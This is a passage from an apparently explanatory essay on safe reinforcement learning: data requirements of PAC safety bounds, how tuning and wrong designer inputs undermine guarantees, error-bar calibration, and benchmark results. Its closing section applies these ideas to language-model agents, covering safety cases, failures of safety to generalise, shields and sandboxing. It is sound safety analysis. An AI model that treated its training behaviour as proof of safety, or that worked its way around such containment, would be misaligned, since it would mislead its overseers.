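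E⁴ needs far more, because Bossens and Bishop count a state as known only after a number of visits that grows like $(STG/\varepsilon)^4$. With ten states, a horizon $T$ of 34 steps, a maximum value $G$ of 10 and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.34, $STG/\varepsilon$ is 10,000. Ignoring constant factors, the agent then needs about $10^{16}$ visits to a state, which would take about five million years at 60 steps per second.

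Most of this comes from the extreme accuracy that the original simulation lemma requires. With the later form of the lemma, an $e$ of 0.0038 keeps the model error at 0.34 even when it counts twice. About 1.4 million tries of each pair are enough to reach that accuracy.

Published experiments use much less data. *CAPSULE* (2026) trains simulated robots for a million steps, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) trains each policy for 20 million.

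| | Steps or tries |
|---|---|
| Standard bound, one pair | 5 million |
| Standard bound, 20 pairs, every update | 300 million |
| E⁴, one state, without constants | $10^{16}$ |
| *CAPSULE*, whole run | 1 million |
| *SB-TRPO*, whole run | 20 million |
| Wendl and colleagues, recorded driving for the fallback policy | 25,000 |

The first three rows are for ten states. The robots in the other rows have continuous positions and speeds, so bounds based on how many times each state-action pair is tried don't apply to them.

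Theorems for continuous systems can also demand a lot of data. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, study systems with random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent wind. Their method tries one control setting after another and accepts only those that should keep the system in a safe region with a chosen probability. To try $N$ settings, the agent needs about

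$$N^{(2\nu+n)/(2\nu-n)}$$

runs of each, where $n$ is the number of state variables and $\nu$ measures how smooth the dynamics are. For sufficiently smooth systems, they give $N^3$ as enough, which is a billion runs per setting for $N = 1{,}000$. With four state variables and $\nu = 7$, the exponent is only 1.8, and the requirement falls to about 250,000. Their experiment tried 1,000 settings on a simulated vehicle and estimated the safety of each from 200 runs.

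The experiment also shows that a cautious learner may find out little. The strictest version allowed a 10% chance of being outside the safe region at any given time. Its predictions of how safe other settings were had a mean squared error of 0.70, for probabilities between 0 and 1. Without constraints, the error was 0.002. The large error doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees accurate predictions only for certified settings.

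### Too much exploration

Kawaguchi argues that PAC algorithms explore too much. They keep exploring until their model is accurate enough for the proof, and they collect little reward in the meantime. He observes that papers on these algorithms rarely reported experiments, or reported them with tuned parameters for which the guarantee no longer held.

He tested this on a chain of five states, where the best policy is to go to the far end but the agent can get an easy reward by staying at the start. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, no value exceeds 20, so every policy meets a guarantee with a tolerance of 20 or more. Interval estimation did reasonably well only with settings for which the guarantee no longer held.

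Kawaguchi's algorithm is optimistic in a more limited way. For each state-action pair, the agent adds $h$ imaginary observations of the best possible next state to its $n$ real observations. The effect of this optimism shrinks like $h/n$, whereas the error bars in interval estimation shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$. After 10,000 real observations with $h = 8$, $h/n$ is 0.0008 and $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.01.

In the river example with a ladder in the pit and a bridge that never holds, this agent estimates the chance of a safe crossing as $8/(n+8)$ after $n$ falls. It gives up on the bridge after 148 falls, or after 19 with $h = 1$. Interval estimation gave up after about 700 falls and R-max after about 1.8 million.

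The guarantee is weaker because the theorem compares the agent with the best model it could reach after $h$ more observations, rather than with the true optimum. If the bridge holds one time in ten, crossing is worthwhile, but an agent with $h = 1$ has a 14% chance of falling on its first 19 attempts and never trying again.

Wendl and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the exploration bonus on a simulated pole-balancing task. Regret was lowest with an intermediate bonus, because the agent failed to enlarge its safe region when the bonus was small and spent too long exploring when it was large.

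### What tuning does to a guarantee

Defenders of the theory can reply that theorems are mainly useful for designing algorithms, because they show what the error bars should depend on and when the agent should fall back on a safe policy. The constants come from worst cases that a particular robot may never encounter, so an engineer can set them by experiment.

There is some evidence that the guarantees hold in practice. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a method called RL-SGF on a simulated agent that has to avoid obstacles. With a sampling parameter of $N = 10$, less than 0.4% of the policies produced during training violated the constraint, and with $N = 400$ none did. CPO, a widely used method, also stayed safe in this test, so the result doesn't show how much the theory behind RL-SGF contributed.

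The reply is convincing for constants that affect only reward. If an engineer sets the exploration bonus badly, the agent earns less reward, which the engineer can see and correct. The reply is less convincing for constants that keep the agent safe.

The clearest evidence comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, in which an algorithm such as SafeOpt adjusts a few settings of a machine and tries only values it has certified as safe with a Gaussian process. As in the SafeMDP tests, programmers often set $\beta_t$, which determines the width of the error bars, to 2 instead of using the formula from the theory. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested this shortcut in a fairly benign simulation, and 2,862 of 10,000 runs had safety violations. The paper acknowledges that practitioners have reported good results with such shortcuts, but objects that nobody can tune $\beta_t$ on the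 real machine, because they would find out that a value is too small only when it led to an accident.

Tuning in a simulator avoids the accident, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is. Choosing among many settings can also make the chosen one look safer than it is. Suppose an engineer tries 20 settings for 100 runs each and keeps one that had no violations. Even if every setting has a 3% risk per run, there is a 62% chance that at least one will have no violations. The engineer then needs fresh runs with the chosen setting to estimate its risk.

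### When the designer's numbers are wrong

Some inputs are easy to supply. E⁴ needs upper limits on the reward and cost of one step. Bossens and Bishop point out that designers can often find these limits when the reward or cost represents a physical force or a limited resource, such as energy or money.

It is much harder to supply $B$, an upper bound on the unknown function's norm, which limits how irregular the function can be. If the kernel has a height of 1, a single bump with the kernel's shape and a height of $c$ has a norm of $c$.

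Suppose a designer sets $B = 2$, but the safety value is 0 except for one dip to $-3$, far from all measurements. The agent measures roughly 0 whether or not the dip exists, so its data can't correct the designer's guess. At the bottom of the dip, the agent's error bar reaches down only to $-2$. If the safety threshold is $-2.5$, the agent wrongly certifies that point as safe.

Researchers disagree about how serious a limitation it is to assume a known bound on the RKHS norm. Brogat-Motte and colleagues consider such a bound a reasonable minimum of prior knowledge, and suggest using a cautious overestimate when it isn't available. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls the assumption a severe limitation and concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation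 via superconvergence* (2026) adds that reasonable prior knowledge doesn't generally yield any upper bound on the norm.

The sceptics have the better argument. A deliberately high estimate protects the agent only if it exceeds the true value, and a designer without an upper bound can't tell whether it does. A large safety margin also increases the amount of data needed. In the formula by Prajapat and colleagues, raising $B$ from 2 to 20 widens the error bars in the earlier example from 7.4 to 25.4 standard deviations, which takes about 12 times as much data to offset. Brogat-Motte and colleagues set the safety parameters heuristically in their own experiment.

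An agent could instead estimate the norm from data. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* infers it from how quickly the approximation error falls as data accumulate. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Any such method still requires an assumption about the function between measurements, because the measurements alone cannot rule out a dip there.

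*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* proposes LoSBO, an alternative to SafeOpt that uses a Lipschitz constant instead of the norm. Engineers may find this constant easier to judge, since it limits how fast a quantity changes from one place to the next. But setting it too low is still dangerous. In the SafeMDP example, the agent certified everything within three metres, assuming that the safety value changes by at most 0.1 per metre. If the true limit is 0.2, the safety value may reach the threshold after 1.5 metres.

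A small error in the Lipschitz constant can have a large effect when an agent plans many steps ahead. In the earlier table of prediction errors, raising the constant from 1 to 1.1 increased the limit after 50 steps from 50 mm to 1.16 m. A designer who assumes the constant is 1 when it is actually 1.1 therefore gives the robot a safety margin about 23 times too small.

In Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), collecting less data than the theorem requires can remove protection against a wrong input, such as the minimum transition probability $\tau$. Suppose the designer sets $\tau = 0.1$, so that every possible accident should happen at least one time in ten, but the bridge fails one time in fifty. The general-purpose interval requires about 7,900 practice crossings, during which the agent is practically certain to see a fall and reject the bridge. An engineer who trusts $\tau$ could reduce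 the number to 29, as calculated earlier, but this bridge has a 56% chance of holding for all 29 crossings, in which case the agent would certify it.

### Error bars from neural networks

A theorem guarantees that a Gaussian process is calibrated when the dynamics have a known bound on their norm, but no such theorem covers the neural networks used in most of the larger experiments. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) suggests recalibrating these networks' one-step predictions, which usually means widening or narrowing the error bars until they contain the right share of some test data. The same paper warns that without good calibration, an agent's uncertainty doesn't provably guide its exploration.

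Poor calibration is worse for safety than for exploration. If all the error bars are half as wide as they should be, the agent can still identify where its model is most uncertain and explore there. But it will also certify as safe some actions that it would have ruled out with correct error bars.

Recalibration also corrects error bars only on average. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of learned models, points out that good calibration overall doesn't ensure good calibration in rare situations that matter for safety. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 predictions with 95% error bars, including 100 when it is close to an obstacle. The model is perfectly calibrated on average if the error bars miss 500 times, even if those misses include all 100 predictions made near an obstacle.

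The review also notes that an error bar doesn't guarantee which states the robot can reach. The theorems by Prajapat and colleagues and by Wendl and colleagues assume error bars that hold for all states and actions at once. One-step recalibration doesn't provide such error bars, and the test data come from earlier policies, which may have avoided states the new policy visits.

### Independent benchmarks

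An algorithm's designers usually choose the tasks they test it on. Benchmarks compare several algorithms on the same tasks, but mostly cover popular methods that lack the guarantees described here.

*CRAX* (2026) measures how far each method exceeds its cost budget on average during training, as a fraction of that budget. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to respect a speed limit, all the methods met the budget at the end of training, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it earlier. P3O exceeded it by more than the whole budget on average. Over all eight tasks, P3O learned most efficiently, but it had the highest violations on seven.

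*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tests similar methods on planning problems from industry. On a task with limits on stocks and equipment, CPO and two related methods soon learned to respect the stock limits. FOCOPS, the only method to stay within the budget in the humanoid task, learned more slowly than these three and ended up with more violations, so a method's safety on one task is a poor guide to its safety on another.

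Methods designed to be safe also fall well short of the guarantees in the theorems. *CAPSULE* reduced violations substantially but did not eliminate them. On a simulated hopping robot, it had the fewest violations of any method tested. In another test, TRPO-Lag earned more reward because it ignored the constraints. *SB-TRPO* considers a method's reward for the best result only if the method is safe with a probability of at least 50%, well below the 95% or 99% in the theorems.

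These benchmarks neither confirm nor refute the theorems, because the methods they test don't satisfy the theorems' assumptions. They show that an agent can exceed the budget for much of its training and still finish within it, so tests of a provably safe algorithm have to record every violation during learning.

### Agents built on language models

In 2026, AI agents still in training or testing reached real computer systems. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) proposes structured arguments that such training is safe.

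The bounds in the earlier sections could serve as evidence in such an argument only if someone could supply their inputs. For an agent that reads and writes text, the state includes everything it has read so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, 1,000 fragments can form about $10^{4{,}699}$ different texts, so a bound that grows with the number of states is useless. The simulation lemma still holds, but nobody can guarantee the accuracy of a model that must predict how websites and people will respond.

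Bounds that rely on similarity need a distance measure under which similar texts call for similar actions. A measure based only on wording can fail, because deleting "not" from an instruction changes very little of the text but may reverse its meaning.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) suggests that safe behaviour is especially hard to transfer. Its theory covers a standard class of control problems, not language models. In these problems, the mapping from the task to the best controller has a higher Lipschitz constant when the controller must also be safe. This means that a small change in the task can require a larger change in behaviour.

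In one of its experiments, learners imitated either a safe or an unsafe teacher. On tasks they had trained on, the error was about 2.6 with the safe teacher and 2.3 with the unsafe one. On new tasks, it rose to about 3,904 with the safe teacher and 50 with the unsafe one. If language-model agents behave similarly, good behaviour on the training tasks is weak evidence of safety on others.

A shield's guarantee holds more easily in practice because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. Running the agent in an isolated environment limits what it can affect, but the designer still has to correctly list everything that can happen.

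Counting accidents over many runs can also bound an agent's risk without a model of the environment. If an agent completes 300,000 independent runs without an accident, its risk is below one in 100,000 per run with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to tasks of the same kind and to an agent that no longer changes, so it does not cover an agent still in training, which changes with every update.
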